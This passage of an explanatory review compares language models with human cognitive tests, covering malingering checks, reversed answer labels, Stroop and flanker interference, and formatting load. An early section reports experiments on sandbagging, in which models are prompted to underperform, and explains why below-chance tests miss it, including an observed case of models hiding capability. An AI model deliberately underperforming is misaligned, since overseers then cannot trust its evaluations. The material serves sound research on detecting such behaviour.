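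The clinical literature still gives scores below chance great weight. *A Retrospective Analysis of Rates of Malingering in a Forensic Psychiatry Practice* (2025) calls them the best determinant of malingering, and *Effort, symptom validity testing, performance validity testing and traumatic brain injury* calls them its *sine qua non*, or indispensable condition. The second claim is too strong if most malingerers never score that low. When Sherman, Slick and Iverson wrote an earlier set of criteria in 1999, they expected many malingerers to score below chance. Later research showed that this test misses many, if not most, malingerers, and in *Multidimensional Malingering Criteria for Neuropsychological Assessment* (2020) they dropped the separate category of "definite" malingering that had rested on it.

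Greve, Binder and Bianchini (2009), in *Rates of below-chance performance in forced-choice symptom validity tests*, compared three of these tests in 1,032 people who reported brain injuries, toxic exposure or chronic pain. People were more likely to score below chance at least once on a set of tests than on a single test, and they did so more often on sections that seemed harder than on sections that seemed easier.

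Researchers have also looked for hidden knowledge in the pattern of answers. Orthey and colleagues asked students to fake red-green color blindness while picking the green square from each of 100 pairs. They analyzed the 73 students who said they had mixed right and wrong answers. For about half of these students, the squares varied in transparency, which made some pairs look harder than others. A truly color-blind person would guess on every pair. Among the students, 28% had accuracy that changed significantly with apparent difficulty, compared with 5% of simulated guessers. The students hid their knowledge well enough to score near chance, but some revealed it by answering the way they thought a color-blind person would.

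Even a very low score doesn't establish the motive. Sherman and colleagues accept such a score as proof of deliberate deception, but people with factitious disorder also feign symptoms deliberately, without an external reward. A finding of malingering therefore also requires a clear external incentive. *American Academy of Clinical Neuropsychology (AACN) 2021 consensus statement on validity assessment* (Sweet, Heilbronner and colleagues, 2021) adds that the clinician has to infer that the incentive is driving the behavior. This is close to the definition of deliberate underperformance for a model, which also requires the consequence to cause the bad answers.

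### The clinical test applied to models

Jon-Paul Cacioli, an independent researcher, gave the forced-choice test to Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3.5-mini in *Below-Chance Blindness* (April 2026). He preregistered the study, publishing his predictions and analysis plan before collecting the data. Each model answered 500 questions in each of four subjects from MMLU-Pro, a graduate-level test with ten options per question. It answered every question under four kinds of instruction, for a total of 24,000 trials across the three models. The models had to reply with a single letter and no reasoning.

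One instruction asked the models for honest answers, and another told them to underperform deliberately, as if they were much weaker. A third warned them that examiners would scrutinize their errors, but didn't ask them to do badly. The fourth had three versions, which told the models to answer like a struggling student, contradict the consensus, or pick the option they thought least likely to be correct. Each version was used for about 167 questions per subject.

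Cacioli planned to continue with the method if at least 3 of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below chance (10%) under the instruction to underperform, but none did. Each cell of the table gives the percentage of correct answers under three instructions: answer honestly, underperform, and pick the least likely option.

| Model | Physics | Law | Psychology | Economics |
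|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 27.4, 16.6, 10.8 | 26.4, 15.6, 15.1 | 57.6, 41.8, 34.3 | 49.2, 30.0, 24.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 33.8, 26.8, 3.0 | 30.0, 30.6, 12.0 | 63.2, 61.6, 5.4 | 54.6, 54.8, 2.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 25.7, 22.4, 5.4 | 27.4, 23.8, 8.4 | 62.6, 60.4, 3.0 | 52.2, 51.2, 3.0 |

Qwen and Phi mostly ignored the instruction to underperform, giving the same letter as in the honest condition on 61% to 89% of questions, depending on the subject. Llama followed it and missed 35% to 70% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, but its accuracy stayed above 10%.

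The wording of the instruction may partly explain why scores didn't fall below chance. A much weaker model would guess, so a model that imitated one perfectly would score at chance, which is 10%. The result shows that this way of asking for underperformance doesn't produce below-chance scores in these models. It is weaker evidence about a model that has a reason to keep its score as low as possible.

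When told to pick the least likely option, Qwen and Phi scored below chance, averaging 5.7% and 5.0% correct over the four subjects. The results for individual subjects are less certain because each has only about 167 questions. Cacioli writes that the low scores would remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the binomial formula supports this only for the four scores of 3% or less. Two other scores were 5.4%, and guessing would produce a score that low about 2.5% of the time. In law, Phi's 8.4% is compatible with guessing, and Qwen's 12.0% is above chance.

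Cacioli concludes that Qwen and Phi can avoid right answers but do not do so when told to underperform. But with ten options, avoiding the right answer takes less knowledge than giving it. Suppose a model can recognize two absurd options and knows nothing about the other eight. If it is asked for the least likely option, it picks an absurd one and is never right. If it is asked for the best option, it guesses among the other eight and is right 12.5% of the time. A below-chance score on a ten-option test therefore shows that a model knows something about the options, but not that it has identified the right one. With two options, avoiding the right answer takes as much knowledge as giving it, since ruling out one answer identifies the other.

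The clinical test would also have missed the sandbagging that OpenAI observed. On 400 four-option questions, a guesser gets 100 right on average, and only a score of 85 or lower, about 21%, counts as below chance. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol were still right 68.9% of the time. That result alone would give no reason to suspect that the models could do better.

### A shift towards certain letters

Llama's wrong answers had a pattern of their own. Under honest instructions it used the ten letters about equally often. When told to underperform, it chose E 31.8% of the time and F 26.1%. Cacioli summarizes the change with normalized entropy,

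H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log 10

where pᵢ is the share of answers that went to letter i. H is 1 if a model uses all ten letters equally and 0 if it always gives the same one. Llama's value fell from 0.977 to 0.793.

This pattern sometimes raised Llama's score. On physics questions whose right answer was E, its accuracy was 32.7 percentage points higher when it was trying to do badly. A model that was avoiding right answers would have chosen E less often on these questions.

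The options always appeared in their original order, so Llama might have chosen E and F because the wrong options there were tempting. Cacioli's *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) tests this possibility with the same models and the same 2,000 questions. For each question, he shifted all ten options by a random number of places, with those at the end returning to the start. Llama's answers should stay at E and F if it was choosing by letter, and move with the content if it was choosing particular wrong options.

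Only Llama followed the instruction to underperform clearly enough to qualify for this test. Its accuracy fell from 38.0% to 21.7%. In the original order, it chose E 51.2% of the time. The first study used the same model and questions but found 31.8%, so the size of the shift evidently depends on details of the set-up.

Cacioli planned to call the behavior position-based if Llama kept the same letter on more than half of the questions after the options moved. Llama kept the same letter on 37.3% of questions, followed the content to a new letter on 19.7%, and did neither on 43.0%, so the planned test was inconclusive. A further check, with five randomly sampled answers per question, was also inconclusive.

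The overall distribution of letters, on the other hand, barely changed.

| | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Llama's answers, original order | 51.2% | 17.2% | 12.1% |
| Share of Llama's answers, options moved | 49.9% | 17.5% | 12.8% |
| Accuracy when the right answer was at this letter, options moved | 72.1% | 33.3% | 34.0% |

When the right answer was in position A, Llama's accuracy was 4.3%. Cacioli describes the result as an "attractor", meaning that the instruction draws the model's answers towards the middle of the list, whatever options are there.

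In the same figures, content still affected Llama's choices. If Llama had ignored the options' content, it would have chosen E about half the time wherever the right answer was. But it chose E 72.1% of the time when E was right, and it chose F and G about twice as often as usual or more when they were right. If it had drawn letters at random from its overall distribution, about 8% of its answers would have followed the content to a new position, compared with the 19.7% that did. Llama therefore still favoured right answers, but a strong bias towards E led it away from some of them. In signal detection terms, this looks more like a shift in criterion than a reversed ranking of the options.

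A sudden concentration on a few letters is a promising warning sign because an evaluator can see it from the printed answers alone. Qwen, which ignored the instruction, showed no such change, and moving the options under honest instructions did not produce one. But the evidence comes from one small model and one very explicit instruction. Cacioli acknowledges that other stressful prompts might cause the same concentration without sandbagging, and that a more capable model might choose wrong answers by their content and show no shift. His design also can't distinguish the letter E from the fifth position, because E was always fifth in the list. Phi's results are another reason for caution, because it favored J in the first study, especially when told to underperform, but chose D most often under that instruction in the follow-up.

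### Below chance by accident

Even a score far below chance would not prove that a model was sandbagging. Suppose a model selects the right answer to 45 of 50 two-option questions but swaps the letters, printing "A" for B and "B" for A. It would get 5 questions right. A model that knew the same 45 answers and concealed them all could print the same letters.

The error has to be systematic to push a score below chance. A model that attached letters to its choices at random would score at chance, but a consistent error can lower the score further with any number of options. Suppose a model knows 80% of the answers on a ten-option test, guesses on the rest, and always prints the letter after the one it means. It would get every question it knows wrong and a tenth of its guesses right, so it would score 2%. This is slightly lower than any score Cacioli obtained by asking for the least likely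 option.

Misreading a cue can also produce consistently wrong answers, without any right decision behind them. If the less valuable set in Tsuji's test had always contained more coins, a man who judged value by the number of coins would have been wrong every time. The backward rankings of human and AI texts that Laubrock found were errors of this kind, with no sign that they were deliberate.

Clinicians can largely set these explanations aside because their questions are simple and people rarely confuse "choose the green square" with its opposite. We can't assume the same of language models, which sometimes fail to connect an answer to its letter. The possible causes Cacioli lists for a below-chance score also include quirks of instruction-following and of how a program selects the output. He therefore treats such a score as compatible with deliberate avoidance but not as proof of it.

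Sandbagging differs from a reversed letter mapping in that its errors depend on how someone will use the answers. A model with reversed letters should do equally badly when nothing is at stake, but recover when it can answer in words. A sandbagging model should recover when the consequence is removed, even if it still has to answer with letters. Finding the right answer in the model's internal states would not distinguish the two, since it would be there in both cases.

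## Whether reversed or conflicting responses cause the predicted errors

An experimenter can provoke mapping failures by telling a model to print "No" for a correct answer and "Yes" for a wrong one. The first two predictions from human research were that such a reversal should cause errors without changing the model's judgment, and that reversing meaningful words should cause more errors than reversing letters or digits.

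### Reversing the answer words

*Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that bears on both predictions. (This is not the over-personalization study by Jang, Jun and Lee.) Four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered questions in mathematics, science, trivia and academic subjects, then judged whether their own answers were correct. In further tests, they judged whether one statement follows from another and whether a response is safe. The material stayed the same, while the instruction changed which response stood for which judgment.

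The table gives the AUROC of the models' answers, computed from the difference between the two permitted responses' logits. The first value in each cell is for the natural assignment, such as "Yes" for correct, and the second is for the reversed one. Letters have no natural assignment, so their first value is for A meaning correct, entailed or safe.

| Responses | Correctness | Entailment | Safety |
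|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, No | 0.788 → 0.617 | 0.864 → 0.514 | 0.894 → 0.793 |
| True, False | 0.779 → 0.593 | 0.865 → 0.510 | 0.891 → 0.702 |
| 1, 0 | 0.794 → 0.769 | 0.833 → 0.738 | 0.887 → 0.869 |
| A, B | 0.744 → 0.726 | 0.812 → 0.767 | 0.889 → 0.829 |

In all three tasks, reversing either pair of words did more harm than reversing the digits or the letters, as dimensional overlap predicts. Digits and letters are not perfectly neutral, perhaps because 1 often stands for "true" in computing and A comes before B. On correctness, the models did worse with letters than with words when neither was reversed, so comparing reversed words with letters would have understated the harm done by reversing the words.

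A model that ignored the reversal and kept using "Yes" and "No" in the ordinary way would rank the cases backwards, so its AUROC on correctness would be 1 − 0.788, or 0.212. The average of 0.617 lies between this value and the one expected from full compliance, but the models differ widely. The next table covers correctness only, and its "Yes" column averages the results for the separate datasets. Jang and colleagues added Gemma after they had settled on their method, so the averages above exclude it.

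| Model | "Yes" means correct | "No" means correct | "False" means correct | "0" means correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.763 | 0.479 | 0.469 | 0.754 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.756 | 0.579 | 0.453 | 0.711 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.826 | 0.665 | 0.787 | 0.796 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.828 | 0.802 | 0.753 | 0.838 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.801 | 0.740 | 0.709 | 0.803 |

When the words were reversed, Llama's answers no longer separated right from wrong, while Qwen2.5-14B's performance fell only slightly. The smaller Qwen did better with "False" than the larger one, so the table doesn't show that larger models are consistently better.

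### Separating the judgment from its expression

Jang and colleagues needed a measure of the model's judgment that does not depend on the answer words, because worse answers alone do not show that the judgment survived. They began with a linear readout of the final-layer state just before the answer. Its direction, w, is the average state for right answers minus the average state for wrong ones, under the ordinary question "Is the proposed answer correct?" The score for a new state h is w · h.

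Under the ordinary question, a correct answer leads to both the judgment "correct" and the word "Yes", so this direction, w, reflects both the judgment and preparation for the word. To separate them, Jang and colleagues ran each of many items under two instructions and subtracted one state from the other. They then removed the average difference, since a shift that is the same for every item cannot change the ranking, and found the directions in which the remaining differences varied most. This last step needs no information about which answers were right.

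The directions, usually about eight, form the columns of a matrix E. Each has length one and is perpendicular to the others. The isolated judgment uses the direction

w_isolated = (I − EEᵀ)w

Here Eᵀw measures how far w points along each of the directions, and multiplying by E rebuilds that part of w. I is the identity matrix, which leaves w unchanged. The formula therefore subtracts from w the part that lies along directions that vary with the instruction.

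Suppose a state has only two coordinates, one for the judgment and one for the coming word, and the readout w is (0.8, 0.6). Under the ordinary question, a right answer has the state (1, 1) and scores 1.4, and a wrong one has (−1, −1) and scores −1.4. After the reversal, the right answer has (1, −2) and scores −0.4, and the wrong one has (−1, 2) and scores 0.4, so the readout ranks the wrong answer above the right one. The instruction changes only the state's second coordinate. Setting the second coordinate of w to zero gives (0.8, 0), which scores right answers 0.8 and wrong ones −0.8 under both instructions.

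Jang and colleagues estimated E from ordinary changes of format, such as "Yes" to "True" or A to B, and from negated questions about entailment and safety. They held out the reversed words and the negated correctness question, "Is the proposed answer incorrect?", for the test. For the last column of the table, they fitted a separate readout to each condition using correct labels, which shows how much information was available in that condition.

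| Condition | Model's answer | Isolated judgment | Ordinary readout | Readout fitted to the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated question | 0.665 | 0.802 | 0.650 | 0.805 |
| "No" means correct | 0.617 | 0.781 | 0.640 | 0.805 |
| "False" means correct | 0.593 | 0.787 | 0.665 | 0.803 |
| "0" means correct | 0.769 | 0.809 | 0.787 | 0.810 |

The readout had an AUROC of 0.815 on the ordinary question. The isolated judgment stayed close to this value in every condition, although it scored slightly below the fitted readout when "No" or "False" meant correct. Changing only the symbols barely affected the ordinary readout, which scored 0.798 when A meant correct and 0.792 when B did. Its score dropped more when the meaning of a response changed. Removing three directions estimated from the negated questions reversed almost as much of this drop as removing all eight.

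The ordinary readout and the model's answers tended to fail in different cases. When Qwen2.5-14B judged trivia answers under the negated question, its answers were as good as before, at 0.853, but the readout fell to 0.174. The model had applied the reversal, so it now said "No" to right answers, and a readout that partly detected "Yes" ranked right answers below wrong ones. With Qwen2.5-7B on academic questions, the answers failed instead, falling from 0.757 to 0.351 because the model mostly didn't apply the negation, while the readout stayed at 0.733. The isolated judgment worked in both cases, at 0.829 and 0.767.

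These readouts learned from the correct labels, so they could detect the truth rather than the model's judgment. Jang and colleagues therefore fitted another readout to the models' own answers to the ordinary question and removed the same directions from it. They applied it under the negated question to items where a model had contradicted itself by answering both questions with the same word. Llama did this on 78% of the items in one set of science questions. On such items, the isolated readout still matched the model's ordinary answer, with a median AUROC of 0.953 across model-dataset combinations. The model's state therefore contained its ordinary judgment while it printed a word with the opposite meaning. This is close to the definition of a mapping failure, and it supports the prediction that the decision survives a reversal.

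The case is incomplete because Jang and colleagues removed the directions from the readout, not from the model, so the model's answers stayed wrong. They showed that pushing the state along the readout direction at three quarters of the model's depth moves the answer towards "correct". The push changed the logit difference by 2.39 per unit with "Yes" and "No", 1.30 when A meant correct and 0.46 when B did, while random directions had almost no effect. They do not report trying this push with reversed words or negated questions. They describe their result as a separation in the state, not an account of how the model computes its answer. All the judgments had two possible outcomes, and the largest model had 32 billion parameters.

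### Flipped examples and the effect of training

An experimenter can also reverse labels by example, without stating the rule. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters up to eight labeled examples before each question. The labels were correct in one condition and flipped in the other, so that positive film reviews had the label "NEG" and negative ones "POS".

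The study's main measure, the "semantic override rate", is the share of answers that match both the true label and the flipped one. Flipping always changes the label, so no answer can match both and the rate is always zero. The table shows two more informative measures, accuracy and agreement with the flipped labels, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with eight examples.

| Task | Number of labels | Accuracy, correct examples | Accuracy, flipped examples | Agreement with flipped labels |
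|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 2 | 92.5% | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| IMDB (sentiment) | 2 | 93.7% | 48.4% | 51.6% |
| QQP (same question or not) | 2 | 78.4% | 71.6% | 28.4% |
| MNLI (entailment) | 3 | 77.6% | 58.9% | 27.0% |
| AG News (topic) | 4 | 85.6% | 43.9% | 20.8% |

On SST-2, the model followed the flipped labels about half the time. One flipped example lowered accuracy on the sentiment tasks by 5 to 10 points, and eight lowered it by more than 40. Krishna Kumar concludes that few-shot examples cannot override the meaning of a label in models of this size, but these results show a partial effect that grows with the number of examples. The study tested no more than eight examples, so it cannot show where the trend ends.

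The prompt also still included the instruction to classify each review as positive or negative, so a model that ignored the examples was following its instructions. The students in Fitts and Deininger's experiment, by contrast, knew which assignment they had to use. A score near 50% on a two-label task could come from following the examples on some reviews and the instruction on others, or from guessing. We can't distinguish these explanations without a measure of the model's judgment.

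In *SALSA*, Berdichevsky, Nahum-Gefen and Ben Zaken (2025) avoided the conflicting instructions by stating the assignment in the prompt. They asked Llama 3.3 70B whether one statement follows from another. In the first assignment, "0", "A" or "Y" meant that it does, and in the second, the same label meant that it does not. They then fine-tuned a separate version of the model on each assignment. The table gives accuracy under the first assignment, then under the reversed one.

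| Responses | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 90.6% → 89.1% | 95.1% → 94.4% |
| A, B | 91.3% → 90.2% | 94.5% → 94.2% |
| Y, N | 85.5% → 44.7% | 95.4% → 94.0% |

Before fine-tuning, reversing "Y" and "N" lowered performance by about 41 points, while reversing digits or letters lowered it by less than 2. This difference is the clearest behavioral support for the second prediction, and it comes from a much larger model than those that Jang and colleagues tested. However, it comes from only one task, and each result before fine-tuning is based on a single figure with no measure of uncertainty.

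After fine-tuning, reversing "Y" and "N" lowered the model's accuracy by only 1.4 points, less than before. Practice has a similar effect on people. The students whose lights had randomly assigned directions made half as many errors on the second day. But fine-tuning on about 2,400 labeled examples also taught the model more about the task itself, and its accuracy with the natural "Y" and "N" rose by 10 points. Still, a model that follows an instruction badly may be able to learn to follow it almost perfectly.

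### Labels that contradict their definitions

A typed decision model is a classifier that reads an input and a list of options and returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. Each option has a short label, such as "billing", and a definition, such as "invoices, payments and refunds", so researchers can make the two conflict. The commercial model Jev introduced this format in September 2026. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2026) studied four small open imitations of Jev, three called LAYA and one called VON, along with ordinary language models, but did not test Jev itself.

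They gave the options their usual labels, then replaced these with letters, then attached each label to another option's definition. The definitions stayed correct, so a model that followed them would do equally well every time. The table gives accuracy on public classification tasks. In two rows, Azizi and colleagues changed how the program writes the options into the model's input, but not the model's weights.

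| Model | Usual labels | Letters | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAYA (typed-decisions version) | 84.9% | 79.7% | 13.6% |
| The same LAYA, labels removed from its input | 80.7% | 80.7% | 80.7% |
| VON | 85.1% | 85.1% | 85.1% |
| VON, labels added to its input | 85.7% | 85.1% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 75.5% | 77.6% | 20.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 83.3% | 79.1% | 52.9% |

LAYA could use the definitions when given only those, but it followed a swapped label over the definition next to it. VON avoided this error only because its program left the labels out of its input. Adding the labels caused the error in VON, and removing them eliminated it in LAYA, so the interference came from the words in the input. This resembles the finding that people perform worse when the assigned response conflicts with a strong natural association. In a separate test with invented business rules, exchanging the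 letters A and B changed LAYA's accuracy by only 0.2 points.

A swapped label is a less clear test than a reversed "Yes", as Azizi and colleagues partly concede. The request includes no instruction to follow the definition over the label, so a model that follows the label has not clearly broken a rule. Adding such an instruction improved LAYA's accuracy with meaningful labels in the business-rule test by only 1.4 points, while replacing the labels with letters improved accuracy by 15 points.

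All four typed models also ignored negation. Azizi and colleagues put "Is it false that" in front of yes-or-no questions, which reverses the right answer. The same LAYA model fell from 64.2% to 35.8% correct, and VON fell from 73.8% to 26.3%. Both models returned almost the same probabilities as before, so each model's two scores add up to about 100%. Telling the models to pay attention to the wording barely helped. Qwen2.5-1.5B, an ordinary language model, did little better, falling from 69.2% to 27.8%.

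This could be a mapping failure, in which a model judges the original statement and then leaves out the reversal. The model could also have failed to process the word "false", like Laubrock's base models, whose internal signal seemed unaffected by "not". Answers alone cannot show which failure occurred. The isolated judgment could help by showing whether the negation changes anything inside the model, but nobody has reported applying it to these classifiers.

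### Conflict from an irrelevant feature

In all these experiments, the conflict comes from the rule that links judgments to responses, but it can also come from a feature that the person or model should ignore. The best-known example is the Stroop test, which John Ridley Stroop published in 1935. People see a color word, such as "RED", printed in blue ink, and have to name the ink color. They respond more slowly and make more errors than when the word and the ink match. In the flanker test, people respond to the middle symbol in a row and ignore its neighbors, which may call for a different response.

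In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave text versions of both tests to 54 open models and compared the results with published human data. In their Stroop test, a written label replaced the ink color. When the word and the label conflicted, the models' accuracy fell from 92.6% to 55.5%, while people's fell from 97.6% to 92.5%. Most of the models' errors were the predicted kind, in which they answered with the irrelevant word instead of the label. They did this on 37.6% of conflicting trials, which accounts for about five-sixths of their errors. People did so on 4.2%.

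The nine models with at least 27 billion parameters did much better. Conflict raised their error rate by about 4 points more than it did in people, and with so few models the true difference could easily be zero. The comparison is also rough, because the people saw colored ink and had a time limit, and the models did not. Hou and colleagues tested no closed models.

The flanker results are harder to interpret because many models could not do the basic task. Only 18 of the 54 models did reliably better than chance even when the neighbors agreed with the middle symbol. Among these 18, conflict raised the error rate by 32 points more than it did in people. *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025), a smaller study, tested six open models of 7 to 72 billion parameters with letters instead of arrows. The models were almost perfect when all the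 letters called for the same response, but only about 40% to 60% correct when the neighbors called for a different response from the middle letter. People are about 93% to 96% correct on these conflicting trials.

De Langis and colleagues point out that the models may not have understood which letter was in the center. A model that responded to the most common letter would be right on every trial without conflict and wrong on every trial with it. The flanker results therefore show that neighboring letters affect the answer, but not that the models identified the middle letter and then failed to act on it.

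Tests with images can present the conflict in its original form, with color words printed in a different color of ink. Patel, Wang and Fan (2025), in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, showed models lists of color words and asked for the ink colors. PNAS Nexus, which later published the study, gives the main figures in its press release *AI fails classic attention test*. When the words and ink colors conflicted, GPT-4o was 91% correct on lists of 5 words, 57% on 10 and 15% on 40. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did well on up to 20 words but fell to 24% on 40. People stay accurate on long lists. When lists mixed matching and conflicting words, the models' accuracy on the conflicting ones dropped almost to zero.

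A Cognitive Neuroscience Society abstract by the same researchers also reports that the models stayed very accurate on matching words and could read the words almost perfectly. The models could therefore see the lists, but these results don't show that they could still tell 40 ink colors apart, because reading a matching word gives the right color anyway. A list of colored nonsense words would distinguish between the two explanations.

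*Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models* (Teker, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) included such a control for single words. CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, identified the ink color of conflicting color words only about 20% of the time. With nonsense words, it identified the ink color about 78% of the time. The meaning of the color words therefore caused most of the errors.

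The same study found that the wording of the instruction can matter as much as the conflict. Qwen2-VL-7B, which answers questions about images in text, correctly named the ink color of conflicting words 60% of the time when the prompt asked only for the ink color. When the prompt also told it to ignore the written word, its accuracy fell to 31%. With other wordings, accuracy ranged from 24% to 97%. A Stroop score from a single prompt is therefore weak evidence of how well a model can ignore the written word.

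*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) created a conflict between word meanings by giving familiar words new definitions. In four open models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, the ordinary meaning interfered with the new one. The interference, measured in log probability, averaged 1.16 when the two meanings were opposites and 3.97 when the new meaning was arbitrary. Fitts and Deininger's students similarly did better with a mirrored assignment than with a random one. The models' result may have a different explanation, though, because a word's opposite is often a likely continuation anyway.

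Few results exist for leading closed models. PNAS Nexus reports that GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 gave results similar to those of the older models in the image test, but its release gives no figures for them. *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* (2026) found a clear difference between two models from 2025 on association tests, in which a model sorts words into paired categories that either follow a stereotype, such as men with careers, or go against it. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy was 8.6 percentage points higher when the pairings followed the career stereotype than when they went against it, and 2 points higher for the science stereotype. For GPT-5, the differences were 0.4 and 0.1 points, neither reliably above zero.

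None of these Stroop, flanker and association studies includes a frontier model released in 2026. The experiments with reversed answer words all used open models with at most 70 billion parameters. Large models did better in several of these tests, so the size of an effect in small models is a poor guide to its size in current models.

### Layers as a stand-in for time

In people, the main sign of conflict is a slower response. A forward pass has no reaction time, but its layers run in a fixed order. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, looked for signs of conflict in how processing changes from layer to layer. They tested 18 language models, with 124 million to 405 billion parameters, and two vision models.

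For the language models, they used questions with a tempting wrong answer. The capital of Illinois is Springfield, for example, but Chicago is larger and better known. They applied the model's final step to the state after every layer, a method called the logit lens, to see which answer the model would give if it stopped there. At layer ℓ, the preference for the right answer is

Δ(ℓ) = log pℓ(right answer) − log pℓ(tempting answer)

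From this they derived two measures. "Time to decision" is the layer from which the model prefers the right answer without changing back. "Change of mind" starts from m, the lowest value that Δ reaches in any layer. If m is negative, the measure is

change of mind = min(0, Δ(L)) − m

where L is the last layer. If m is not negative, the measure is zero. A model with a Δ of −2 in a middle layer and 3 at the end would have a change of mind of 2. If it ended at −0.5, still preferring Chicago, the value would be 1.5.

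Tempting answers generally delayed the decision and increased the change-of-mind measure. That measure did not show the expected effect for logical arguments or for sentences that go against gender stereotypes. It was highest in medium-sized models. On questions about capitals, the smallest model, GPT-2, favored the tempting answer throughout, while the largest, Llama-3.1 405B, favored the right one throughout.

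Measures taken across the layers also improved predictions of people's accuracy, response times, typing corrections and mouse movements over those based on the model's final probabilities alone. However, many combinations of model, measure and human behavior showed almost no relation, and larger models did not consistently predict people better. Hu and colleagues also compare only how hard different questions are for models and people, and do not match particular layers to moments in human thought. Layers are therefore a usable substitute for time only when ranking questions by difficulty.

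The competition between Chicago and Springfield is over which answer is right, so it is part of the decision, not of response mapping. For reversed responses, the closest evidence is the layer-by-layer data from Jang and colleagues. Halfway through the network, their ordinary readout scored 0.786 when "Yes" meant correct, 0.781 when "No" meant correct and 0.783 when the question was negated. At three quarters of the depth, the scores were 0.818, 0.756 and 0.756, and at nine tenths they were 0.813, 0.648 and 0.632. Over the same late layers, the isolated judgment stayed at about 0.8 or above under all three instructions.

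The reversal thus left the middle layers almost untouched and had its effect late, where the model prepares its response. Late information about the reversal does not explain this, because when the prompt stated the response format before the question, the models' states already identified the format almost perfectly before any answer. The order is consistent with the stage account of human responses, in which a judgment comes first and is then mapped to a response. However, a readout at each layer shows only when information becomes readable, not when the model uses it.

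## Whether a second task interferes with answering

People have trouble selecting two responses at once. The third prediction from human research is therefore that a second task should interfere more when it requires its own response than when it only adds material to read.

A fair test of a model uses prompts of equal length and shows whether the model makes a worse decision or expresses the same decision badly.

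### A formatting rule on top of a problem

*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) compares following a formatting rule to prospective memory, which is remembering to do something later. Three models had to solve problems from TriviaQA (factual questions), MMLU and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) while following a rule, such as writing only in capitals or ending with a set phrase. Each cell gives accuracy without a rule, then with one.

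| Problem | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One TriviaQA question | 88.8% → 88.9% | 92.2% → 91.5% | 91.1% → 90.7% |
| One MMLU question | 82.2% → 76.5% | 77.8% → 68.4% | 81.1% → 71.3% |
| One arithmetic problem | 93.3% → 85.9% | 87.8% → 84.4% | 94.4% → 83.3% |
| Three arithmetic problems | not tested → 26.7% | not tested → 76.7% | not tested → 64.4% |
| Five arithmetic problems | not tested → 53.7% | not tested → 77.8% | not tested → 61.1% |

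The rule lowered MMLU accuracy by about 6 to 10 points. On single arithmetic problems, adding a rule lowered o4-mini's accuracy from 93.3% to 85.9%. The paper's most striking figure, a drop from 93% to 27% for the same model, compares one problem without a rule to three problems with a rule. No model was tested on three problems without a rule, so we can't tell how much of that drop came from the rule and how much from the extra problems. o4-mini also did better on five problems than on three, which is hard to explain if a growing load caused the errors.

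Some of the loss may come from the marking. The MMLU marking program looked for a phrase such as "The answer is (B)" and otherwise took the first capital letter from A to D. In a reply written entirely in capitals, that letter could belong to an ordinary word. For arithmetic, the program took the last number in the reply, so a postscript that mentioned another number would make it mark a right answer wrong. The TriviaQA marking accepted the right answer anywhere in the reply and ignored capitalization, and the rule hardly lowered accuracy there. But the trivia questions also needed less reasoning, so this pattern doesn't prove that the marking was at fault.

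A formatting rule changes the form of a reply but doesn't call for another one, so it is not a second task in the sense used in human studies. Mittal's test in the opposite direction comes closer, because it added a problem with its own answer to a writing request that already contained a rule. With the writing request alone, the models followed the rule 86% to 89% of the time. Adding one or more problems, or an article to summarize, lowered this by 1 to 20 points.

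This second loss is in expression, since the program checks only the form of the reply. But the added problem often changed what the model had to do to follow the rule. One prompt asked for a rap that ended with "Peace!" and no further words, then for a summary of a news article. The model ended the rap correctly but broke the rule by writing the summary after it. Mittal examined all 187 replies in which a model solved the added problem but broke a rule that it had followed without the problem. By Mittal's descriptions, the model followed the rule in one part of the reply but not throughout in 169 of them. In many of these replies, the model may have thought the rule applied only to the first request, so the loss is at least partly due to a conflict between instructions.

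A more prominent rule with a reminder at the end raised compliance to between 90% and 100%. That version also left out the original writing request, so the models had less to do. In a separate experiment that changed only the reminder, average compliance rose by 1.7 to 5.8 points.

*The Format Tax* (2026) reports that asking for structured output lowered reasoning performance in every open-weight model tested, while recent closed models showed little loss. Most of the lost accuracy returned when the model reasoned freely first and formatted its answer afterwards. The models could therefore format a finished answer, but they did worse when they had to work the answer out in the required format. This suggests that the loss comes more from choosing a worse answer than from failing to express a good one.

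### Several problems in one prompt

Giving a model several problems in one prompt lowers accuracy even without a formatting rule. *REST* (2025) found this for several reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. *Evaluating LLMs with Multiple Problems at once* (2024) reported that models solved several reasoning problems from one source about as well as single problems, but did worse when the problems came from different sources.

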